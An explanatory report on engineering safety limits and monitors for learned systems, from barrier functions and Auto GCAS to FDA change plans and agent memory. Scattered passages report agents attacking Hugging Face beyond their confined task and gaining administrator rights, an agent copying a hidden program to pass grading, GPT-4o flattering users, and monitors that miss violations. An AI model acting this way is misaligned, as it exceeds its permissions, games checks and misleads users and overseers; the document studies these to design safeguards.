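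The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers, which Sha presents as a working example of the principle. The normal controller is complex and optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

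A fallback this simple may be too crude for a group of robots that must avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not require the fallback to be verified in advance. A switch checks the fallback's planned commands while the system runs, and if a new plan fails, it keeps the last plan that passed. The researchers proved that this design is safe and applied it to teams of robots and groups of F-16 aircraft, where it prevented collisions although the neural networks in control sometimes issued unsafe commands.

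### Slowing down before the limit

A Simplex switch lets a robot drive at full speed until the last moment and then brakes hard. A control barrier function limits the robot more gradually. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the system's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Every command must then satisfy

h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer sets. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative if h starts at zero or above. Mathematicians call a set of states forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves, and *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) uses this property as its definition of a safe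 set.

For a robot that must stay at least 1 metre from a person, h = d − 1, where d is the distance in metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the distance may shrink at up to 0.5(d − 1) metres per second.

| Distance d | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 | 1 m/s |
| 1.4 m | 0.4 | 0.2 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 m | −0.2 | The robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or more |

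A filter between the learned software and the wheels enforces this limit by choosing the permitted command closest to the software's output. At 1.4 metres, it reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.2 m/s but leaves a command of 0.1 m/s unchanged.

The robot's brakes limit how large α can be. A robot that follows the speed limit exactly slows at a rate of α times its speed. At 3 metres, with α at 0.5, this is 0.5 m/s². With α at 2, the robot would be allowed to travel at 4 m/s at the same distance but would have to slow at 8 m/s², which few loaded robots could do.

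The person's movement also changes the distance. If someone 1.4 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, it must back off at 1.2 m/s. If it can't reverse that fast, no available command satisfies the condition and the guarantee is lost. Small errors can weaken the guarantee without removing it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a slightly larger set than the one its designer specified. If slipping wheels can add 0.1 m/s to the robot's approach, h can fall to −0.1 ÷ 0.5 = −0.2, so the robot may come as close as 0.8 metres. The designer can compensate by setting h = d − 1.2.

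### When limits block one another

Robots must also keep clear of each other. A fleet of twenty has 190 pairs, and each pair needs its own condition. A simple way to enforce these conditions is to allow each robot half of the permitted approach speed. Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle, 3 metres apart, may then each advance at 0.5 m/s. They slow down as they get closer and almost stop when the gap is close to 1 metre. Neither can pass and nothing makes either one reverse, so they stay stuck indefinitely while satisfying every condition.

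This is a deadlock, and no barrier condition will clear it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the field, distinguishes safety, which means staying inside a set, from liveness, which in control theory corresponds to settling at a goal. Barrier functions provide only safety. The designer needs another rule to get the robots moving, for example that the one with the lower serial number reverses. Deadlocks can also involve more than two robots, as when four at a crossing each wait for the next to move. A rule that no robot may enter the crossing until its exit is free would prevent this.

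Limits can also contradict each other. Suppose a robot stands in an aisle with one person 1.2 metres in front of it and another 1.2 metres behind, both walking towards it at 0.5 m/s. The limits allow each gap to shrink at no more than 0.1 m/s, so the robot would have to move away from both people at 0.4 m/s, which is impossible. The designer has to decide beforehand what the filter should do in such a case. Standing still is usually sensible, since people can see a stationary robot and walk round it.

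### Shields for learned behaviour

Some safety rules concern sequences of actions rather than distances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes how to generate a filter, called a shield, automatically from such rules. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". Generating the shield also requires a simplified model of the surroundings that shows which states each action can lead to. A program marks every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the agent can no longer avoid a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

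Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge for each move or each minute of waiting, and must never run flat before it reaches a charger. With five units left and a charger four moves away, it can wait for one minute, which leaves four units for four moves. If it moved away instead, it would have four units for five moves. It would still have charge but could no longer reach the charger, so the shield blocks the move.

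A shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so the manufacturer can replace the learning algorithm without rebuilding the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues see the need for a model of unsafe actions as the method's main drawback. The original shields also enforced a fixed set of rules. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) extends the method to rules that change while the system runs, which would suit a warehouse where the closed areas vary from hour to hour.

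*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) includes shields and Simplex switches in a wider plan for testing and supervising learned controllers. Under this plan, a learned controller may propose any action, but its authority to move the machine depends on the safety mechanism.

### Fences and permissions

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle's control system prevents it from crossing. As with the wall in the Simplex example, the system has to act before the vehicle reaches the boundary. A delivery drone that flies at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop. If its position may be wrong by 5 metres and it flies another 3 metres in the 0.2 seconds its control system takes to react, the system must trigger braking 45.5 metres inside the fence. In a yard 90 metres wide, the drone could never reach full speed without breaking this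 rule. EU machinery law also includes movement limits of this kind.

For software agents, the equivalent is a permission limit on which files an agent may read, which commands it may run and how much money it may spend. The operating system or the service that receives a request checks the permission, so the limit holds regardless of the model's reasoning. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not an action limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite instructions that confined them to one specified weakness.

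Some of an AI system's actions cannot be undone, such as paying a stranger or emailing private data. An operator can require a person to approve these actions and let the system take reversible ones automatically, which keeps the number of approvals manageable. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible as long as a backup exists and the system can't delete that too.

Computer systems usually grant permissions to anyone who has the right password or digital key. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had working login details, so the servers accepted them. Keys that expire after an hour and work for only one job would reduce this risk, as would limiting which networks an agent can reach.

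Agents that communicate can also combine their permissions. Suppose one agent is allowed to read customer records but not send email, and another is allowed to send email but not read the records. If they can exchange messages, the first can pass the records to the second, which can email them out. To prevent this, the operator has to check what the two agents can do together.

### A system that takes over from the pilot

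The US Air Force has used an action limit on fighter jets since 2014, although it overrides a human pilot instead of an AI. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

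As Hobbs and colleagues explain, Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates where a single recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft and compares that path with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called three times over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

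The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead other pilots to do so. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

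Researchers in 1995 defined a nuisance activation by having pilots fly towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery is nuisance-free if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. The pilot can select a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, which gives less protection. A test pilot quoted by Edwards Air Force Base describes further changes since 2010 to the predictions, recoveries and altitude margins, meant to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations.

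Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The US Navy is to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. A count of saves cannot confirm that estimate, because it leaves out the crashes that happened anyway. It also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups.

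Two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of 2014, flying aircraft without Auto GCAS, which the Air Force had only just begun to install, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico, and the other lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East. The second might have died even with Auto GCAS, because its designers kept it from activating during landings. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling and at very low speeds. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and then asked the US Air Force to speed up its Auto GCAS upgrade. The new software was still in testing in October, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (自由時報, 2026).

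Pilots might also take more risks if they rely on the system. One of its developers, quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, told them not to use it as "a crutch" and to fly as if it were not there.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers only hazards that someone has written down, and an ordinary load can introduce a new one. Suppose a warehouse robot carries a pipe that sticks out 0.6 metres in front, but its software measures distance from the robot's housing. The robot stops 1 metre from a person, as the barrier function requires, but the end of the pipe is only 0.4 metres away.

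Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee also fails when the real machine differs significantly from its model. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 m/s instead of 2 metres, and a switch set for a dry floor will act too late. The designer can always assume a wet floor, but then the robot will brake earlier than necessary on most days.

Faulty sensors cause similar errors. If a distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too high, the robot stops 0.7 metres from the person instead of 1 metre, and the filter does not detect the error. Designers therefore add checks for missing signals and implausible values. These would detect a dead sensor, but probably not an error of 0.3 metres. Designers must also decide what the system does after a fault. A warehouse robot can simply stop. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a system it relies on has failed, because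 a wrong reading might make it fly the aircraft into the ground.

Finally, the AI component must not be able to alter the limit. Sha says engineers need to verify this protection, and also that the simple controller runs on time and works despite faults elsewhere. Protecting the limit is easy with a relay whose only connection to the learning software is the wires it controls, but harder on a shared computer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on one of the company's internal services, and an agent with such rights could switch off any permission check running on the same machine.

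### When every agent keeps its limit

The robots queuing in front of the fire exit comply with every limit described so far, because those limits apply to each robot separately and don't restrict how many may gather in one place.

The same thing happens with any resource that agents share. Suppose each of the twenty robots may draw up to 3 kilowatts while charging, but the circuit can supply only 40 kilowatts. Thirteen robots can charge at once, but a fourteenth would overload the circuit even though every robot is within its own limit. If 1,200 software agents may each send 100 requests a minute, together they can send 2,000 a second, which may be enough to bring down a service that could easily handle one agent.

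The operator could divide the 40 kilowatts equally and allow each robot 2 kilowatts. This is safe but wasteful, because when only five robots are charging, they use 10 kilowatts and leave 30 idle. A shared budget reduces this waste. The operator creates thirteen tokens worth 3 kilowatts each, and a robot must hold one to charge. When it finishes, it returns the token for another robot to use.

Checking for a free charging token and taking it must be a single step, or two robots may both see the last token and start charging. Tokens should expire unless they are renewed, so that a broken robot does not keep one for ever, and the charger must switch off when its token expires. Two budgets can cause a deadlock if one robot holds a charging token while waiting for a place in aisle 3, and another occupies the last place there while waiting for a charging token. Requiring every robot to obtain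 its place in the aisle before its charging token prevents this.

Some software agents can start other agents, so a limit of 50 dollars per agent does little to control total spending if one agent can create a hundred more. The budget should therefore cover the whole job, and each new agent should draw on the share of the agent that started it.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) offers a way to prove that such designs work. Each component has a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. A robot might guarantee that it never charges without a token, assuming that nobody issues more than thirteen. Together, the contracts imply that total charging power stays below 40 kilowatts. Engineers can then design each robot's switch from that robot's contract, without checking all 4²⁰ arrangements of the fleet.

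The proof fails if one component breaks its contract. Enforcing the budget at the shared resource is therefore safer, for example with chargers that deliver no power without a token. This also works for robots from another manufacturer whose software the operator cannot inspect. The operator could also allow no more than two robots in the area around the fire exit at once. But a budget works only for harms that can be counted, and the operator first has to realise that a queue might form there.

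### What the limits cost

Limits can slow a system down. At α = 0.5, the robot approaching a person takes 3.2 seconds to get from 3 metres to 1.4 metres, twice as long as at a steady 1 m/s. With α = 2 and a top speed of 1 m/s, it takes about 1.6 seconds, so the limit adds almost no delay. However, the robot may have to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 0.5 m/s², which could tip over a tall load.

The losses in experiments can be small or absent. Alshiekh and colleagues found that agents with a shield did at least as well as those without one in every task they tried, and in most cases learned better. This is probably because the shielded agents wasted fewer attempts on actions that ended in failure. The researchers could build a good model of what was unsafe in these tasks. If the model is rough, a cautious shield has to block many harmless actions too.

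In a Simplex design, performance also depends on the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that the safe controller may sacrifice performance and that the switch should return control to the advanced controller only once the system is safe and stable. The fallback can limit performance even when it is not in use, because the advanced controller may enter only those states from which the fallback can recover. If a robot's only fallback is to brake in a straight line, it has to slow down before every obstacle. With a fallback that can also steer round obstacles, the robot could go faster, but that fallback is harder to verify.

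Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how often a limit intervenes, how much it changes each command and how large a set of states it still allows. An operator could compare two filters on the same fleet using these figures and the number of orders delivered. The limits also require engineering work. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to systems controlled by deep learning, points out that engineers have to design the switching rule anew for each use.

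## Limits on learning after release

An action limit holds whatever the software learns, but the software's behaviour can still change within that limit. The warehouse manufacturer tested its robots with one set of travel-time estimates. After a month of use, each of the twenty robots has its own estimates and takes its own routes, and nobody has tested any of these versions. To reduce such changes, a manufacturer can limit the learning as well as the actions.

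### How a tested system drifts

Drift is a gradual departure from the conditions or behaviour that the manufacturer tested. It can begin outside the system. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in what the inputs imply. If the warehouse starts selling heavier goods, the robots carry full loads more often, which is covariate shift. If a new floor coating makes the robots take longer to stop with the same load, that is concept drift. Both changes make a system outdated if it doesn't keep learning. A system that keeps learning can adapt to such changes, but *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that it may then diverge from the version a regulator reviewed.

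Drift gets worse when a system's own outputs determine what it learns from next. Suppose a warehouse robot's trip normally takes 60 seconds through aisle 3 and 70 through aisle 2. One day a fallen pallet delays the robot in aisle 3, and the trip takes 120 seconds. The robot averages this with its old estimate and gets 90. It now chooses aisle 2, so it never measures aisle 3 again, and the estimate stays at 90 even after the pallet is removed. If the robot shares this estimate, its neighbours avoid the aisle too. Two exploratory trips after that would lower the estimate to 67.5 seconds, and the robot would choose aisle 3 again. Designers therefore often make such systems occasionally try options that look worse, although this makes some trips slower.

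Feedback can also hide the damage. Suppose hospital software detects 90 per cent of the patients who have an illness, doctors test only the patients it flags, and the records list everyone else as healthy. The manufacturer then retrains the software on these records. If each new version finds 90 per cent of the recorded cases, the second version finds 81 per cent of the real cases and the fifth finds 59 per cent. Yet every version scores 90 per cent when measured against the records. ISO/IEC define control, in the engineering sense, as comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting the difference. Here the expected output comes from the system itself, so the comparison does not reveal that the software is missing more patients.

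### Learning from users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users sent it many racist and sexist messages, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote two days later that the company had tested Tay under many conditions and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this attack. Some of the posts are not evidence that Tay learned from users, because users could make it echo a sentence by typing "repeat after me".

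ChatGPT went through a slower version of this loop in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it. The new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful plans. It did not learn during conversations, but OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. OpenAI later concluded that this signal had weakened another one that had kept flattery in check. The automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began restoring the previous version a few days later. Unlike Microsoft with Tay, OpenAI had a chance to stop the loop because it trained the model between releases, but its tests did not measure flattery.

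### From frozen models to free learning

Manufacturers can allow more or less learning after release. The table runs from the strictest option to the loosest.

| Option | Who controls the change | Adaptability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The manufacturer, before release only | All learning in use |
| Learning offline, release after testing | The manufacturer, at each release | Any response to changes between releases |
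| Learning within fixed bounds | The system, inside a range that the manufacturer sets | Responses outside the range |
| Free learning with rollback | The system and whoever supplies its data; people can only undo the result | Nothing in advance, but a rollback erases useful learning along with the fault |

Afdideh and colleagues note that manufacturers of medical devices generally freeze a device's model once it is on the market. A frozen model still goes out of date, and regulators may not find out. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse-event reports on AI devices, which found that a gradual decline in performance does not count as an adverse event and so never enters the FDA's database.

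Testing an update before full release is harder for a self-organising fleet than for a single device. Companies often install an update on a few machines first. Suppose two of the twenty robots receive software that predicts which aisle the other eighteen will choose and sends them down the emptier one. Both get faster, so the company updates the rest. All twenty now make the same prediction and crowd into the same aisle. The trial correctly measured the update's effect on two robots, but the company needed to test it on several different shares of the fleet, including all twenty robots.

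Bounds keep a learned value within a tested range. The manufacturer might let each travel-time estimate vary between 40 and 120 seconds. If a collapsed shelf blocks aisle 3 for an hour, no robot can learn an estimate above 120 seconds, and if the other aisles take longer than that, robots will keep driving into the blocked one. Even narrow bounds can allow large effects. If two aisles differ by one second, a permitted change of two seconds in every robot's estimate can send the whole fleet from one to the other.

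Rollback only works if somebody notices the fault, has a good version saved and can tolerate the harm done in the meantime. If the robots save their estimates at midnight, go wrong at 9 a.m. and are reset at 3 p.m., the warehouse runs badly for six hours and loses whatever the robots correctly learned that day. Restoring the old estimates may not clear a jam that has already formed, because a jam can persist after its cause is removed (hysteresis).

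### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a written procedure for controlled learning. It reviews a device at one point in time and assumes that the device will stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and a significant change normally requires a new application. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency power to approve planned changes together with the device. An optional document, the predetermined change control plan, describes these changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts the plan should contain, and the 2025 edition keeps them.

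The manufacturer lists each change it plans to make and says how often it will happen, whether a person or the software itself will install it, and whether it will apply to every device or only those at certain hospitals. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and limiting it to specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that stay within the device's existing purpose. Typical changes include retraining on more data of the same kind and adding support for a new camera.

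For every planned change, the manufacturer writes a test protocol describing how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer must compare the new version with both the original device and the current one. If the new version misses a threshold because of the change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

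In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, including the risk of bias against particular groups of patients. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

A change outside the plan usually needs a new application, even if it is an improvement. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when patients become unstable and finds that it can now predict instability. The plan did not include prediction, so the manufacturer is not allowed to offer it. In another example, the plan lists the change to a ventilator program, but the manufacturer has to judge the results by a different standard from the one in the protocol, so the change also needs a new application.

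The plan can cover software that updates itself. In the FDA's public webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that defining "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates may help, and urged companies to discuss such plans with the agency early. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an approved plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning. The EU has no equivalent procedure for medical devices, according to Afdideh and colleagues, although its machinery law addresses self-evolving behaviour.

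### A hypothetical plan with thresholds

A hypothetical company's software warns nurses when intensive-care patients become unstable. The original version detects 90 per cent of such episodes and raises 40 false alarms per 100 patient-days. The plan allows one change, retraining the model twice a year on new recordings from the same monitors to reduce false alarms. For each test, the company gathers 1,000 new episodes from hospitals that supplied no training data. Doctors who cannot see the software's output decide which patients were unstable, which prevents the software from learning from its own records.

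| | Threshold | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes detected | At least 88% | 89% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Detected in the worst age group | At least 85% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-days | At most 32 | 31 | 29 | 26 | 27 |
| Decision | | Release | Release | Reject | Reject |

Version 4 is one point worse than version 3 but three points worse than the original. If each version only had to come within two points of the previous one, detection could fall from 90 to 70 per cent over ten releases without any version failing the test. Version 5 detects the most episodes overall but fails because it misses too many in one age group.

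The impact assessment has to justify the thresholds. Software that detects 88 per cent of episodes misses 20 more in every thousand than the original did, but gives at least 8 fewer false alarms per 100 patient-days. Because of chance, a measured 88 per cent is compatible with a true rate about two points higher or lower if the test includes 1,000 episodes, and about six points higher or lower if it includes 100. A more cautious plan would require the lower end of that range to meet the threshold.

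### A real update and a trial of automatic decisions

Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans, has gone through such an update. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version when the lung measurement is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected the disease in 37 of the 83, and the old one in 34. The new version also correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0 per cent of the other patients, compared with 86.6 per cent for the old one.

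The update passed, but the thresholds were lenient. The plan required the program to detect more than 30 per cent of cases and allowed a margin of 10 percentage points when comparing it with the first version. The gain of three patients could be due to chance, and both versions detected only 11.8 per cent of patients with well-preserved lungs. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The update was also a single change that engineers designed and tested, so it is weak evidence of how the procedure would work for a device that retrains itself.

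Afdideh and colleagues tried to automate the decision. Their system, AEGIS, retrains a model whenever new data arrive, tests the candidate on a fixed set of patients and then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians or rejects it. A separate alarm warns if the version already in use is at risk. They tested AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version detected 72.3 per cent of cases, and AEGIS was supposed to allow a drop of up to 1.5 points. A later candidate, trained partly on data from another hospital, detected 70.2 per cent and went to clinicians. The next detected 69.7 per cent and AEGIS approved it, although based on the allowed drop alone it should also have gone to clinicians.

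In the last round, the researchers deliberately fed in 25,000 corrupted records. Detection fell to 42.8 per cent, and AEGIS rejected the candidate and raised the alarm. A common overall score, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.912, only slightly below the first version's 0.922. A plan that set a threshold only for that score could have approved the corrupted model. The thresholds in the study were illustrative. AEGIS detects changes in the inputs but not concept drift.

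### Few plans, thinly documented

Most manufacturers do not use a predetermined change control plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them (5.4 per cent). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of these plans publicly disclosed the list of changes, 83 per cent the test protocol and 72 per cent the impact assessment. Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a missed opportunity and suspect that barriers not yet identified explain it.

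Other counts imply a total higher than 43. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 in radiology up to April 2026, 22 of them from 2025. The 28 plans from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 already add up to 50. The FDA's records may partly explain the difference, since the agency's database and the device's own summary disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology devices.

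The radiology review also gave the public documents an average score of 5 out of 8. None described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. Companies may have given the FDA these details in confidence, but a hospital that reads only the public summary cannot tell when its device is supposed to change.

### When the model is frozen but the agent is not

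For an AI agent built on a language model, freezing the model leaves much of the behaviour free to change. Its next action a depends on five things:

a = f(w, p, m, t, o)

Freezing fixes only the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The agent's instructions, its stored memory, the tools it can use and what other agents write to it can all still change. The FDA's procedure offers no experience with this problem because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026.

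Experiments with fixed models show that memory and notes can still change how agents behave. In Ashery and colleagues' guessing game, agents preferred M only once they had a few games in memory. In Vaid's experiments, when a new agent received notes from one that had seen a cheat accepted, the notes had about a fifth of the effect of a full memory. Notes can also have a stronger effect. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's newly started agents read the founder's notes and began handing out assignments.

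*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that improve themselves by changing their model, memory, tools or way of organising their work. The last three require no change to the weights. Accumulated memory weakened the agents' safety training, and agents that made or reused tools introduced security flaws. This happened even with leading models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

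Memory can create the same feedback loop as retraining. Suppose a customer-service agent saves its conversations with their ratings and imitates those with five stars. At first it grants refunds in 20 per cent of cases, but because customers like refunds, conversations with refunds make up half of those with five stars. The agent then grants refunds in half of all cases. If customers keep rating in the same way, refunds account for 80 per cent of the five-star conversations in the next round and 94 per cent in the one after. The agent's weights stay the same throughout, so the manufacturer would not detect the change by comparing them with the tested version.

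New tools change what an agent can do as well as what it tends to do. Adding an eleventh tool to an agent that has ten creates ten new pairs of tools, and one pair may combine access to customer records with the ability to send email. A tool's supplier can also change how the tool works without telling the company that tested the agent. A tested version of an agent should therefore include its instructions, memory and tools, and a new tool should trigger a new test, as a new camera does in an FDA plan.

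The options for limiting a model's learning apply to memory too. An operator can erase it after every task, which would have removed most of the copying in Vaid's experiments, but the agent then has to rediscover the same broken file each time. A person can approve notes before they become permanent. Notes can expire after a month, or be restricted to facts, with no instructions, which also requires filtering what other agents send. Or the operator can let the agent write anything and keep daily copies to restore. The operator usually controls how the memory changes, even if the manufacturer froze the model, because the memory is stored on the operator's computers.

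Restoring one agent may achieve little if the others keep what they have learned. If the population has settled on M, an agent that returns with an empty memory loses points until it also chooses M. Clearing the shared notes doesn't help either if the agents' weights already encode the habit, as OpenAI found when it erased its agents' first message board and a new one appeared within days. To undo a change in a group, the operator has to find every place that stores it and reset them all together.

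## Monitoring the parts that cannot be directly controlled

An operator can reset a group of agents only after noticing that its behaviour has changed. A monitor is a component that detects such changes by checking behaviour against a criterion. It raises an alarm but corrects nothing itself. Because a monitor needs no control point on the part it checks, an operator can use it on components that accept no useful commands.

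### Watching a part from outside

Suppose each warehouse robot recognises people with a learned vision module that the manufacturer bought from another company. Training has set millions of numbers inside the module, none of which is a rule that an engineer could read and edit. The supplier keeps its training data secret and may change the module in an update. The manufacturer can replace the module but cannot directly adjust it to detect kneeling people more reliably.

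Software agents can also act too fast for anyone to direct them. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. A person might skim a list at that pace but could not investigate each action before the next one.

Even so, all such parts have inputs, outputs, resource use and effects that other components can measure.

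| | Vision module | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness and sharpness of the image | Instructions, files and messages received |
| Outputs | Number and position of the people reported | Commands issued and text written |
| Resource use | Milliseconds and memory per image | Computing time, money and network traffic |
| Effects | Emergency stops, contacts with the bumper | Files changed, services that slow down |

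A fault may show up in only one of these rows. If dust covers the lens, the image blurs, but the module may still report an empty aisle in the usual time. Effects are the most direct evidence of harm, but they come last, since a bumper detects a person only on contact.

### What each monitor misses

The simplest monitor checks events against a formal rule while the system runs. For the fire exit, the rule might be that a robot entering the zone in front of the door must leave within 60 seconds. The monitor starts a timer when a robot enters, clears it when the robot leaves, and raises an alarm if the timer reaches 60 seconds. It doesn't examine the robots' software, so it works with robots from any manufacturer. Unlike a shield, it doesn't need a model of what could happen next, but it raises the alarm only after a robot has broken the rule.

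A rule that requires something to happen needs a deadline before a monitor can detect a violation. No record of events can show that a robot has broken the rule "every order eventually leaves", because the order might still go out tomorrow, but a monitor can check "every order leaves within two hours". A monitor can also miss a violation if it receives inaccurate data. If a robot's position report is wrong by 3 metres, the robot may be blocking the door while the monitor places it outside the zone. And if each robot leaves after 50 seconds but another takes its place, the door stays blocked even though no robot has broken the rule limiting how long it may stay.

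Another kind of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training or test data. For two related measurements, engineers can calculate how unusual a combination is:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the distances of the two measurements from their averages, in standard deviations (the usual size of a random variation), and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose a robot's load and its motor current have a correlation of 0.9, because heavy loads need more current. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D is an ordinary 1.5. If the load is 1.5 above and the current 1.5 below, D is 6.7. With normally distributed measurements, D exceeds 3 for only 1 per cent of ordinary readings, so the monitor raises an alarm. Neither reading would look strange by itself, but together they suggest a faulty load sensor.

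An unfamiliar input may be harmless, such as staff uniforms in a new colour. Missing concept drift, where the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes, is more serious. When the new floor coating makes the robots take longer to stop, a monitor that checks only loads and speeds does not detect the change.

An independent sensor can detect that kind of change by measuring the result. A ceiling camera could time how long robots take to stop, or reveal that a robot's own distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too high. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but a third lets the monitor use the majority reading. How much a second sensor helps depends on whether the two fail for the same reasons. If each is wrong once in 1,000 readings and the errors are unrelated, both are wrong at the same time once in a million readings. If a tenth of the errors have a shared cause,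 such as steam, that rises to about once in 10,000.

A person can also serve as the independent check. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes robots that explored tunnels in a contest under a single human supervisor. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object. For software agents, the equivalent is a record that the agent cannot edit. If an agent reports that its code passed the tests, the monitor can look up the result on the test server.

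Many language models can also be monitored through the reasoning they write out before they act. A second model can check this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of cheating or sabotage. During one training task, an OpenAI agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead. Before submitting the copy, it questioned in writing whether this undermined the integrity of the grading, and decided that it was fine. A test of the finished program would have found nothing wrong, since the copy was exact. Agents that tried to mislead the automated graders were also highly explicit about it in their reasoning, according to OpenAI's technical report.

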